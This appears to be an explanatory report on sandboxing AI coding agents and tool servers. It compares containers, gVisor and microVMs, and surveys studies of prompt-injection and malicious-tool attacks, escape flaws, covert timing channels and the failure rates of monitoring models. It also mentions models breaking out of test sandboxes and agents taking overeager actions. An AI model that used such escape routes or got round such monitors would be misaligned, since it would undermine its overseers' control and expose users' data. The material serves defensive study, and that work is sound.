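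A program needs a capability called `NET_ADMIN` to set firewall rules inside a container, and Docker doesn't grant it by default. AgentBox must have this capability at start-up and drop it before the server's own code runs, because otherwise the server could delete the rules.

Another problem is that the user approves an exact URL, but this type of firewall filters by IP address. AgentBox looks up the IP address for each approved host name once, at start-up, and allows traffic to that address. If the service later moves to a different one, a legitimate server loses its connection until somebody restarts it. Many unrelated websites can also share one IP address, especially when they use the same content delivery network, so a server with permission to contact one of them may be able to send data to another.

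### The delay

Containers add little delay. Bühler and colleagues found that AgentBox added between 89 and 321 milliseconds to a server's start-up on a MacBook, and between 181 and 433 on a Debian virtual machine. The relative increase was largest for small servers. The Google Maps server, for example, took 76 milliseconds to start on Debian without the container and 395 with it. Once a server was running, the container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds on the Mac and 0.29 on Debian to each operation, such as reading a file or fetching a web page.

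These figures exclude the time needed to download and install the package. That could take far longer than starting the container, so the first launch may take seconds. Even so, a server usually starts once per session, and each call to the language model takes much longer than anything measured here.

### Watching a server to learn what it needs

A manifest based on source code can miss behaviour that appears only when the server runs. Several research tools therefore run the server in a controlled setting and record what it accesses.

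*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit as a check to run before installing a server. It first searches the server's code for risky patterns. It can then start the server in a Docker container, send hostile inputs to its tools, and record the resulting system calls, file accesses and connections with eBPF, a monitoring facility in the Linux kernel. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the monitored run flagged all nine, while the code search flagged only the two written in Python because it can't yet analyse JavaScript.

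This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received exactly the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from a misleading name to outdated packages. The score may mostly reflect what any such server does when it starts. The collection also contained no safe servers, so the experiment can't show how often the tool raises a false alarm. And hostile inputs reveal what an attacker can make a server do, which may be a good deal more than the server needs for honest work. A permission list copied from that log would be too generous. (The monitored run also requires privileged Docker containers, an awkward choice for testing suspicious code.)

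Getting unfamiliar servers to run is a large part of the difficulty. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted unique fake secrets in files and environment variables, started servers from 100 repositories, and looked for the secrets in the output. Only 35 repositories completed even a shallow scan. In a more thorough second pass over 33 of those, 12 returned planted data or their own inputs in text that a model would read. The scanner sensibly avoids tools whose names suggest deleting, writing or installing, but a user would most want to know the permissions of those tools.

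A container's mounts apply to the whole server, even if only one of its tools needs a given folder. The scanner in *My Credentials, Please* (2026) instead infers which files each tool should be able to read. It then replays malicious calls, along with a benign one for comparison, to test whether the server stays within those limits.

Real accounts are harder to observe safely than files. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) put ten working servers with 122 tools in a container called GrantBox. The servers managed email, Notion pages, Alibaba cloud machines and the like. GrantBox records each request that a server sends to an outside service, including the permissions it uses. Such a log could help someone write a tight list of approved addresses. The experiment, however, measured how often a planted instruction could make an agent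 misuse access it already had.

The attacks succeeded 84.80% of the time, averaged over four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3). They succeeded less often against agents that drew up a plan before acting (79.05%) than against agents that decided step by step (90.55%). Newer models may resist more of these attacks. The container could not stop them because it was designed to protect the test machine, and the attacks went through accounts that the servers had permission to use. In terms of the rule above, this means every attack had its *N* inside *P*.

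None of these methods can detect a rug pull in advance. A log is still useful for setting permissions, because limits based on the server's benign behaviour remain in force after that behaviour changes.

### What strict settings break

None of the AgentBound experiments measured how many benign servers still work when a manifest restricts their access. Newer studies have measured the loss of function from access restrictions, mostly for coding agents, which need broader access than a typical tool server.

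Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, ran a small coding agent through 410 trials, some with malicious instructions planted in the files it read. One setting combined a Docker container with no network, read-only mounts for protected files, and some checks before each action. They observed no harm from any attack in that setting. But the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in another, and every task it failed involved an upload. When a program outside the container delivered approved requests for the agent, the uploads worked again, but some thefts also succeeded.

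Network restrictions also caused the most disruption in *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents under a strict profile derived from US government security standards. About a third of the trials (675 of 2,051) ran into at least one block. Network restrictions blocked actions in 500 trials, missing privileges in 283 and file system restrictions in 158, with some trials hitting several kinds. Five of the 88 tasks produced half of all the blocked actions, and 14 produced none. This suggests that a few well-chosen exceptions to strict defaults could restore much of the lost work.

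*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested 340 attacks on a coding agent that was fixing real software bugs. The attacks pursued 85 malicious goals, each in four different ways. One way was to give the agent a malicious tool that did its advertised job but also carried out the malicious goal. For example, `validate_patch` checked a code change as promised and then silently deleted `/etc/gshadow`, the file that holds group passwords on Linux. Without a defence, all 85 attacks by malicious tools succeeded.

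Those attacks ran inside isolated containers, so a "success" means damage within the container, which makes the 100% hard to compare with the AgentBound results. A user loses very little when a disposable container loses its own copy of `/etc/gshadow`. The 100% matters more for attacks on things a user would deliberately put in the container, such as source code and keys.

Joos and Pradel then blocked every system call outside a fixed list. This stopped all 340 attacks, but it also cut the share of bugs the agent fixed to 8.24%, compared with 72.94% under their full system. The drop occurred mainly because the list didn't let the agent write to the project it was supposed to repair. Any user of AgentBound would have granted access to that folder, so the experiment exaggerates how much a sensible manifest would reduce the repair rate, but it fairly measures the effect of applying a single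 strict policy to every task.

### Permissions that fit the server but not the task

Joos and Pradel's deeper objection is that no fixed list can suit open-ended work. Adding a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a terminal opens, may be necessary for one task and an attack in another. A list that allows the change for the first task also allows the attack in the second. They accept that a fixed policy may be enough for work with a known pattern. That surely covers a weather or maps server, but not one that runs arbitrary commands.

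Research on skills also supports this. *SkillScope* (2026) defines excess privilege relative to the user's current request, because a skill's action can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. A manifest written once per skill can't express that difference.

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *SkillGuard*, an Android-style manifest system for skills, and checked its vocabulary against 1,260 real skills. The vocabulary covered 99.93% of what those skills touched. In attack tests, the attacks' success rate fell only from 35.3% to 20.7% for instructions that blended in with the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. SkillGuard checks an agent's actions and doesn't rely on a container, so these results don't transfer directly to AgentBound. But they show that a manifest can have a nearly complete vocabulary and still provide fairly modest protection. Pan and colleagues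 conclude that some high-risk permissions need finer limits, such as lists of approved targets.

Permissions can also apply to individual calls. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested this with unmodified third-party servers on an isolated network. Checking each call against a list of grants stopped unauthorised writes, but it couldn't stop a secret from being sent as ordinary text to a destination on the list.

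The full AgentBouncer system tries to judge each action in context. A fixed list settles about 97% of system calls, stored decisions settle nearly all the rest, and a language model decides the few that remain, about eight per task. The model receives the user's task and the tool's description, and can block a single file deletion while the tool continues its advertised work. With this system, 7.06% of the malicious-tool attacks succeeded, and the agent fixed as many bugs as it did with no defence. Handwritten rules that checked only the agent's requests to its tools let 89.41% of these attacks through, because a request to `validate_patch` looks harmless.

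The judge added about 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took a minute. It also lacks a container's main advantage, which is that its limits hold no matter what anyone writes, because the judge is a language model and an attacker can try to persuade it. Attacks with a cover story in the user's task succeeded twice as often as the others (14.12% against 7.06%), mostly when the action wasn't clearly harmful in itself. Joos and Pradel recommend using the judge alongside least-privilege access control.

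## How much stronger is a virtual machine than a container?

A virtual machine removes the biggest structural weakness of a container by giving confined code its own kernel, so the code can't escape the sandbox directly through a flaw in the host's kernel. The benefit varies a lot between products because some run virtual-machine software that is more than a year old or expose parts of the host unnecessarily. A virtual machine also doesn't limit the folders, network access and keys that a user deliberately gives to a tool server.

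### One kernel for every container

Containers share a kernel, and one serious flaw in it can defeat all of their limits at once. Such flaws are common. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel vulnerabilities in the two years to May 2026, against a combined 11 for five sandbox engines (the software that does the isolating). The comparison overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix with a possible security effect, and many of the bugs are in drivers that a container can't use. But even if only one in 300 of the kernel vulnerabilities were usable from a container, that would still be about as many as the five engines had in total.

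### Where a system call goes

Suppose Ana's document server opens a file. In an ordinary container, the call goes directly to the host's kernel, which checks it against the filter, finds the file in the container's own file tree and opens it. runc, the program Docker uses to create containers, has already set up the limits and isn't involved in the call.

gVisor, a sandbox developed by Google, puts a second kernel in between. This is a user-space kernel, meaning a program that answers most system calls itself so that few reach the real kernel. Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, describe its two main parts. gVisor intercepts the server's call and hands it to the Sentry, which reimplements much of Linux. Because this call involves a file, the Sentry passes the request to a separate process, the Gofer, which handles file access on the host. The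 Sentry still makes some system calls of its own, but a filter limits it to 84 kinds. An attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry first, and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can use.

System calls take longer under this design, and programs that depend on certain newer Linux features fail because the Sentry doesn't provide them.

A microVM is a small virtual machine that has its own kernel and is designed to start quickly. Firecracker is the best-known program for running them, and Amazon uses it for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services, according to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026). In a microVM, the document server's call ends at the guest kernel, which runs inside the virtual machine. If the file isn't already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel sends a read request to a virtual disk. Firecracker, an ordinary process on the host, receives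 the request and fetches the data.

An attacker inside a microVM can try to take over the guest kernel, which may be easy, since some products run the guest's programs as root. But that gives the attacker control of only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in Firecracker's emulated devices or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. Firecracker's filter limits it to 55 kinds of host system call, so an attacker who took over Firecracker would still be fairly restricted.

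### Flaws in the program that builds containers

Attackers can escape a container through flaws in the software that sets it up, as well as through flaws in the kernel. In November 2025 the runc project disclosed three high-severity flaws in how runc prepares a container. It didn't check carefully enough that the files it was mounting or writing to were the ones it expected. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) explains that a malicious container could exploit this to change protected kernel settings, and that each of the three flaws could lead to a full escape. OSV's *CVE-2025-31133* lists two lesser consequences of one of the flaws, crashing the host and exposing information about it.

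The mistakes in runc were so serious because the settings belonged to the kernel that the container shares with the host. In a microVM, the equivalent settings belong to the guest.

The attacks depend on how a container starts, and Sarai notes that people who run only trusted images aren't exposed. The risk applies to someone who tries a stranger's tool server from an unfamiliar image. Running the container's programs as an ordinary user blocks attacks that use two of the three flaws, so the `--user` and `no-new-privileges` options in Ana's entry would have helped. For the third flaw, Sarai suggests rootless containers. AppArmor and SELinux, the two main add-on access-control systems for Linux, can't stop the full form of the third attack.

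This type of flaw keeps recurring. Andronchik and Lokhmakov trace at least three earlier runc vulnerabilities to similar mistakes, and they classify 13 of the 16 vulnerabilities in runc's history as escapes. Two alternatives to runc, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws. The maintainers of LXC, an older container system, consider a container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure, so they don't count escapes from one as security bugs.

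### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five sandbox products for AI-generated code on a single Linux server, using the default settings. Three use microVMs, one is gVisor, and one uses ordinary containers. They assumed a single operator who runs untrusted code on their own machine, much like someone running tool servers on a Linux laptop.

To measure contact with the host's kernel, the researchers recorded the different kinds of system call that each engine made while the sandbox ran a light task and a heavy one. The light task printed a line of text 100 times. The heavy task started Python and loaded two data-analysis libraries, also 100 times. The researchers also tested whether code in the sandbox could reach 14 risky kernel functions, and ran 28 checks for host details visible from inside the sandbox.

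| Product | Engine | Kinds of host call, light / heavy | Risky functions reachable, of 14 | Leaks, of 28 checks | Engine updates, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 5 / 8 | 12 | 1 | None for at least 471 days |
| e2b | Firecracker (microVM) | 13 / 13 | 7 | 0 | None for 399 days (self-hosted version) |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | 22 / 25 | 11 | 0 | Every one to three months |
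| gvisor | gVisor (user-space kernel) | 33 / 41 | 5 | 2 | Follows the latest release |
| daytona | runc (container) | 57 / 62 | 11 | 10 | Current, through Docker |

The system-call counts fit the mechanisms well. Heavier work hardly changes what a microVM needs from the host, because the guest kernel handles most of it. However, the counts only cover calls made during normal work, and an attacker who took over an engine could try others. The engine's filter limits which calls the attacker could make, and two products, microsandbox and daytona, had no filter.

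The leaks were mostly hardware details. Code inside daytona could read information including the host's processor model, total memory and disk serial numbers. An attacker could use these details to recognise the same machine later, and the leaked kernel version to help choose an exploit. None of the leaks exposed the user's documents.

The study's abstract states that the three classes of engine separate cleanly on every structural measure. The column of reachable functions contradicts this, since the container product ties with one microVM product and does better than another. Products within the microVM class also differ widely, from 7 reachable functions to 12 and from regular updates to none in more than a year. (The study can't show how much gVisor or container products vary, because it tested only one of each.)

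### Why reachable does not mean exploitable

Each of the 14 functions has a history of flaws that let attackers gain extra privileges or escape. A function counted as reachable if a kernel accepted the request and passed it to the relevant code. An attack would need a reachable function, an unfixed bug in its code and a way around any remaining defences.

Which kernel the code reaches matters even more. Code in daytona reaches risky functions in the host's kernel, while code in microsandbox generally reaches them in the guest's. A successful exploit of the guest's kernel takes over a virtual machine that the attacker was already inside. The danger to the host is therefore very different, even though both products score 11.

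e2b's guest configuration probably explains more of its lower count than Firecracker's strict filter does, although Andronchik and Lokhmakov credit the filter. The filter restricts Firecracker's process on the host, while programs in the guest send their system calls to the guest kernel.

The arrakis result includes a real weakness. Its guest could use KVM, apparently well enough to start further virtual machines inside the first, which gives an attacker more of the host's virtualisation code to attack. Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed the access with harmless queries and didn't attempt an attack. Removing KVM access would lower the count from 12 to 11.

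Even when an attacker can reach only a small amount of code, that code can contain serious bugs. Firecracker had two published flaws in early 2026 that crossed the boundary to the host. Both were in its own supporting code, and neither was published with a demonstrated host takeover. Over the same two years, runc had four escape flaws, Cloud Hypervisor one and gVisor none. libkrun, the engine behind microsandbox, had no published vulnerabilities of any kind, but it also had no public programme of automated bug-hunting, so that may only be because few people have looked.

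### Was the missing filter Docker's fault?

The container product, Daytona, lacked the system-call filter because its developers had hard-coded Docker's `--privileged` setting, so its poor results don't represent an ordinary Docker container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the filter in Docker 29.5.2 still works by allowlist, permitting 361 system calls unconditionally and refusing any that no rule allows.

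An ordinary container would therefore almost certainly reach fewer than 11 of the 14 functions, but the study didn't measure how many. Most of the ten leaks would probably remain, because they come from sharing a kernel. Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June 2026, according to Prasakis, so outsiders can't easily check whether it has dropped that setting.

### A strong engine with old software

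For runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, fixes nearly always came out on the same day as the public warning. The long delays were in the products built on top of them. By May 2026, arrakis had skipped 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, including one that fixed a possible escape. The self-hosted version of e2b had gone at least 44 days without the fix for one of Firecracker's two flaws. Outsiders couldn't tell which version of Firecracker e2b's cloud service was using.

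The container product was up to date because it took runc from Docker's own packages. Ubuntu 24.04's standard runc package still lacked fixes for the three flaws of November 2025, because its maintainers had judged the changes too intrusive to adapt. Two people using containers on Ubuntu 24.04 could therefore have had quite different protection. gVisor's users were in the best position, because fixes for its four most recent vulnerabilities reached them between 165 and 458 days before the flaws were published.

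A separate kernel still helps when the software is old, since an attacker must exploit the engine's flaw. But a published flaw is much easier to exploit than an undiscovered one.

### Timing leaks that a virtual machine does not stop

Computers keep recently read files in spare memory, called the page cache, because memory is much faster than a disk. If two sandboxes use the same underlying file, code in one can time how long it takes to read part of the file, and so find out whether the other has read that part recently. Abudraham and colleagues tested whether stronger isolation prevents this.

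A first read was faster if another container or virtual machine had just read the same data. This timing difference appeared between Docker containers, between gVisor sandboxes, and between virtual machines whose storage passed through the host's page cache. In one test with Firecracker virtual machines, it reduced the average read time from 551,000 processor cycles to 308,000. When storage bypassed the host's cache, the two averages were nearly equal, at 515,000 and 498,000. Giving the virtual machines a dedicated disk also removed the difference.

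The leak shows which parts of a file somebody has used, but it doesn't expose any contents the attacker couldn't already read. It can still reveal what a user is doing. The researchers watched the program file of a database behind a WordPress site and tried to tell which of six actions a user had just taken, such as publishing a post or logging out. They were right 97.7% of the time under one version of gVisor and 49.7% under another, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They had first recorded each action 30 times on the same machine. They didn't repeat this part of the experiment with full virtual machines.

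Two compromised tool servers could also use the effect to communicate. The researchers sent data between Docker containers at 478 bits a second without errors, and between gVisor sandboxes at 291 to 357 bits a second with error rates below 2%. At the Docker speed, a 400-byte SSH key would take about seven seconds. A server with no network access could in principle pass a key to a server that has network access, provided both can read a common file, as servers built from the same base image often can. The user would have to install two cooperating malicious servers, so this is a minor risk on most laptops. It matters more on cloud machines, where strangers' workloads run side by side.

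### A separate kernel on a Mac

Docker on a Mac runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine. A malicious server that exploited a Linux kernel flaw would reach the other containers and any Mac folders shared with the virtual machine, but it wouldn't yet control macOS. Mac users with Docker Desktop therefore get some of the benefit of a separate kernel by default.

SideKernel, which Prasakis built as a student project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts a new microVM for each coding session. It uses Apple's virtualisation software and a stripped-down Linux kernel. SideKernel gives the microVM full read and write access to the current project folder. If a program in the microVM starts listening for connections, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac. Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could abuse this.

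SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests, as did Docker's own microVM product, while three competitors each passed 12. The tests measured convenience, such as whether a user can paste an image into the sandbox, and Prasakis both developed SideKernel and ran the tests. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security, so the case for its safety rests on the general design of microVMs.

The project's survey shows why convenience matters. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 currently ran them in some kind of sandbox and 35 never had. A third of respondents worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among ordinary developers. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained about having to set up their tools again, eight about networking and seven about sharing files. Only four found their sandbox slow.

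### A scale for comparing boundaries

People use "sandboxed" for everything from a read-only folder to a virtual machine. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* proposes a common scale from 0 to 4 for how hard a limit is to bypass. It scores seven layers separately: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, defines the five levels more fully.

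| Score | Who or what enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No cap on memory |
| 1 | The confined program, if it cooperates | A proxy setting that the program can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass from inside, but an operator can reconfigure | The network rules of e2b |
| 3 | The kernel, irreversibly once applied | Namespaces and system-call filters |
| 4 | The structure of the sandbox, because the protected thing isn't there | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network device |

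On this scale, e2b scores 4 for isolation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because it passes secrets as environment variables that the agent can read. Ana's container would score 3 for isolation and 4 for network, because it has no network connection. georgebuilds warns that a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable keys gives a false sense of security. The post calls this the most common arrangement.

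The scale grades the type of mechanism and does not account for how well it is maintained. A microVM scores 4 for isolation whether its engine was last updated one day ago or 471 days ago. TechRadar also points out that nearly all the published scores come from reading documentation. The scale is therefore more useful for finding a missing layer than for choosing between two products with the same score.

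### Do kernel flaws matter on a laptop?

Nobody seriously disputes that a separate kernel is the stronger boundary, but people disagree about whether a developer needs one. One developer's post on guillaumea.fr, *Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime*, argues that kernel exploits are far outside the relevant threats for a coding agent on a workstation, and that anyone who does worry about them shouldn't run that work on a workstation at all. The developer chose Bubblewrap, a lightweight tool that uses namespaces to build a sandbox that shares the host's kernel.

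An attacker's incentives support this view. One escape on a shared server can expose many customers' data, so it can be worth using a rare exploit there. A laptop usually has easier ways in, and the developer's own setup may contain one. On Linux, the sandboxing software could allow either all local sockets or none, so a developer who needed a tool that used one had to allow them all. If the user's account has access to Docker's control socket, the agent could then reach it too and escape without exploiting a kernel flaw.

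But the argument works better for a careless agent than for a malicious extension. The post's main example is an agent that searched an entire disk for a logo when asked to make a banner. An agent like that won't attack the kernel, but a malicious tool server might, and the post describes tool servers as strangers' code with nearly full privileges. An attacker also doesn't need to develop a new exploit for each laptop, because an exploit for one published flaw, packaged in a popular server, would work on every machine that hadn't installed the fix.

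Exploits may also be getting easier to develop. Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider containment urgent partly because AI models are improving at cyberattacks. They cite a UK AI Security Institute test in which a model completed 22 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. TechRadar reports that capable models have also broken out of test sandboxes.

Prasakis takes a position between the two. SideKernel treats the agent as hostile whatever the cause, but Prasakis accepts that Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, may be enough for some uses even though it shares the host's kernel. No study has compared the two under the same attacks.

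A separate kernel probably adds little protection when the user has reason to trust the server and the laptop running it gets updates promptly. It helps more with unfamiliar code, particularly when the user would otherwise run a stranger's container image as root.

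## How is the agent itself sandboxed, and what is left outside?

A container around a tool server does not restrict the agent that calls it, and a coding agent has its own tools for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages. Developers confine the agent by putting an operating-system sandbox around each command, placing the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine, or running its code on the provider's servers.

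But in several leading products, local tool servers run outside the agent's sandbox, with all the user's permissions. Someone who turns on the sandbox to guard against a malicious tool server may therefore get no protection from that server's code.

### A sandbox around each command

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can start each shell command as a restricted process, using features of the operating system instead of a container image. On a Mac, both use Seatbelt. The agent supplies a profile of permitted operations when it starts a command, and the macOS kernel blocks everything else. On Linux, both use Bubblewrap, which relies on namespaces, as Docker does. The machine's real files appear at their usual paths, but the command can write to only a few of them.

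Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process give up access to files. The process can't regain that access, and any program it starts inherits the limits. One of Codex's test commands is still named Landlock, although Codex's default Linux sandbox combines Bubblewrap with a system-call filter, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Suppose Ana turns on Claude Code's sandbox on a Linux laptop and asks the agent to run her project's tests. According to Anthropic, whose guide covers the sandbox in detail, the command passes through these steps:

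1. The model requests the command `npm test`.
2. Claude Code checks the command against Ana's permission rules. In auto-allow mode, it runs most commands without asking her, because the sandbox limits what they can do.
3. Bubblewrap starts the command in a network namespace with no connection to Ana's network. The command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder.
4. If the tests need to download something, the request goes to a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the host name with an allowlist, which starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks Ana about any new host.
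5. If the sandbox blocks the command, the model may ask to run it again with no sandbox. In Claude Code's manual mode, Ana has to approve this.

Any program the command launches has the same limits, so a hostile installation script can't avoid them by starting another program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the main reason to enforce limits in the operating system. An agent can inspect a command before running it, but it can't see or control what the command's child processes do.

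Claude Code can retry commands outside its sandbox, which is a weak point. Users often add permission rules so that Claude Code stops asking about routine commands. A rule that allows `curl`, for example, also approves a retry outside the sandbox, where `curl` can contact any address without a prompt. Strict sandbox mode turns these retries off.

### Different defaults

The Codex defaults below are those that OpenAI documented in May and June 2026.

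| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox | Off until the user enables it | On |
| Files that commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | The user can block chosen files |
| Network | Closed until the user approves a host | Closed |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

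On a Mac, Codex's sandbox works without any setup, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, while Claude Code users have to run `/sandbox` first. Even then, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default if a required package is missing, though organisations can make it refuse to start instead. Claude Code's Linux system-call filter is also optional, and without it a sandboxed command can connect to local sockets, possibly including Docker's control socket.

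A security rule in Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops Bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic's fix exempts only Bubblewrap. OpenAI suggests a command that lifts the rule for every program on the machine, which is simpler but gives any malware there more kernel code to attack.

### When people approve nearly everything

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. This rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests were presumably harmless. But Anthropic also reports that users pay less attention to each request as the number grows, which makes them less likely to notice a dangerous one.

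Sandboxing commands reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%, so users will probably read the remaining ones more carefully. But this figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to supervise by watching for the agent to go off course. This can work when an agent visibly misunderstands a task, but it works much less well against a tool server that steals a key in the background.

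Anthropic has also added an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager. Anthropic therefore recommends it as an extra layer inside a sandbox.

### The whole agent inside one boundary

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in its own microVM. When a user enters `sbx run claude` in a project folder, Docker starts the microVM, shares the folder with it and launches Claude Code inside. The agent can install software and use administrator rights there, because the design relies on the microVM's boundary to contain the agent, not on restrictions inside it.

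Docker's *Isolation layers* explains how the agent can do ordinary development work without control of the host:

- **Containers.** The microVM has its own Docker engine. An agent that needs to build an image can use that engine, so Ana never has to share the host's control socket.
- **Network.** All outgoing TCP traffic passes through a proxy on the host, which permits only approved destinations and can add API keys to requests.
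- **Files.** By default, the agent can change the shared project folder directly. In clone mode, it gets a read-only view of the original and works on a private copy, and Ana chooses which changes to bring back.

A few connections to the desktop remain. For example, a program in the microVM can write text to the host's clipboard, so Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting.

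Claude Code users can also run the agent in an ordinary container. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* includes an example with a firewall that blocks unapproved destinations. Another option is Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a research preview that applies Seatbelt or Bubblewrap to an entire program. Starting the agent with `srt claude` puts its file tools, tool servers and hooks under the same limits as its shell commands. (A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set moment, such as just before the agent edits a file.)

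Anthropic requires one of these wider boundaries, or a virtual machine, for sessions that skip all permission prompts, because the command sandbox leaves too much outside.

A single boundary around everything still gives each extension the access that the agent needs. The runtime must let Claude Code write to its own settings folder and contact Anthropic's servers, so a weather server inside the same boundary can do both, although it needs neither. OpenAI similarly warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its inner sandbox turned off, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

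Giving each tool server its own sandbox avoids this sharing. A user can do this with a container like Ana's or with the sandbox runtime, which Anthropic designed to confine individual tool servers as well as agents.

### Code on the provider's servers

When Claude writes and runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The files last for one session. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so a malicious script can't open the user's SSH keys.

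The sandbox now has to protect Anthropic's own infrastructure and keep customers' sessions apart, because any customer might have supplied the code that Anthropic runs. The user gives up a persistent workspace and the agent's access to local files.

Coding agents need at least a copy of the project. Codex cloud runs in containers that OpenAI manages. During setup, before the agent starts, scripts can download packages and use secrets that the user has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. Because the secrets have been removed, an instruction hidden in the project's files can't make the agent reveal them, though a malicious package that runs during setup could still take them.

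Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines with a default list of approved network destinations. A separate proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues more limited credentials for use inside it.

### What each boundary leaves out

The table shows where each kind of program runs, because a user can't tell from the word "sandbox" on a settings page which programs the sandbox covers.

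| Product and setting | Agent's shell commands | Local tool servers | Hooks and start-up commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command sandbox | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Claude Code, whole process confined | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Codex, default sandbox | Inside | Outside | Unclear |
| Docker Sandboxes | Inside | Outside if added through its gateway | The agent's own hooks inside, approved host commands outside |
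| claude.ai | Inside, on Anthropic's servers | None on the user's machine | None on the user's machine |

Claude Code's command sandbox leaves the most outside. Local tool servers, hooks, the background monitors that come with some plugins, and the command that draws the status line run with the user's full access. Some plugins run code inside Claude Code itself, and any process they start is also outside the sandbox. The agent's tools for reading and editing files are outside too, but they follow permission rules and don't run arbitrary code.

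Codex starts a local server from a command in its configuration file, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*. Calls to servers that the user has configured and trusted run outside the sandbox. Codex's developers chose this because many of these servers need to reach issue trackers, databases and other services that the sandbox would block. OpenAI says the sandbox applies to the commands that Codex spawns, so it is unclear whether hooks and plugins run inside it.

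Docker Sandboxes puts the whole agent in a microVM, so the gap in its protection is easier to miss. A user can add a tool server with a command such as `sbx mcp add playwright --command npx --args @playwright/mcp@latest`, but Docker warns that a local server added this way runs on the host, outside the sandbox. The agent connects to it through a gateway. If the command is `npx`, a third-party package runs on the host with the user's ordinary rights.

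The gateway also accepts a tool server packaged as a container image, which runs on the host's Docker engine. That server gets a container's protection but not the microVM's. A tool server that the agent itself launches inside the microVM would stay there.

Docker Sandboxes can run setup commands on the host if a project's environment file specifies them. Docker shows these commands to the user and asks for approval first.

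### Why Cowork moved its tool servers out

Anthropic's Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work. Its first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine that could access only the user's chosen work folder and a settings folder. Anthropic chose this stronger boundary because many of Cowork's users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. It later moved two parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine.

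The first component moved out of the virtual machine was the agent loop, which passes messages between the model and its tools. When the loop was inside, Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and couldn't help the user fix the problem. With the loop outside, the agent can still respond. Anthropic considers the added security risk minimal because code that the agent runs is still confined.

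That is probably right about shell commands. But in the original design, no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception to its limits, which Anthropic had considered a strength. Moving the loop puts trusted code back on the host, so users depend more on Anthropic having written that code correctly. Anthropic says its custom components have failed where standard ones such as gVisor did not.

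Anthropic also moved local tool servers onto the host because they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, updates to the machine broke software the servers depended on, and some servers had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases.

Only the last reason makes confinement impossible, and it applies only to some servers. A weather server, for example, could have stayed inside the sandbox. Anthropic moved them all outside, arguing that a local server is like any other software a user installs and that administrators should decide which ones to allow. Running servers outside also matches how its Claude Desktop application already worked.

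The virtual machine is meant to protect people who can't evaluate a shell command, but they are unlikely to be able to evaluate a tool server's code either. In a company, an administrator may choose the servers, but someone using Cowork alone must decide without help. If they choose a malicious server, its code can read their files and contact outside addresses without entering the virtual machine. The change did not apply to remote servers.

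### What security software can no longer see

Companies often install endpoint-security software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. If a script in there reads a folder and opens a connection, the software detects only a single process running a virtual machine.

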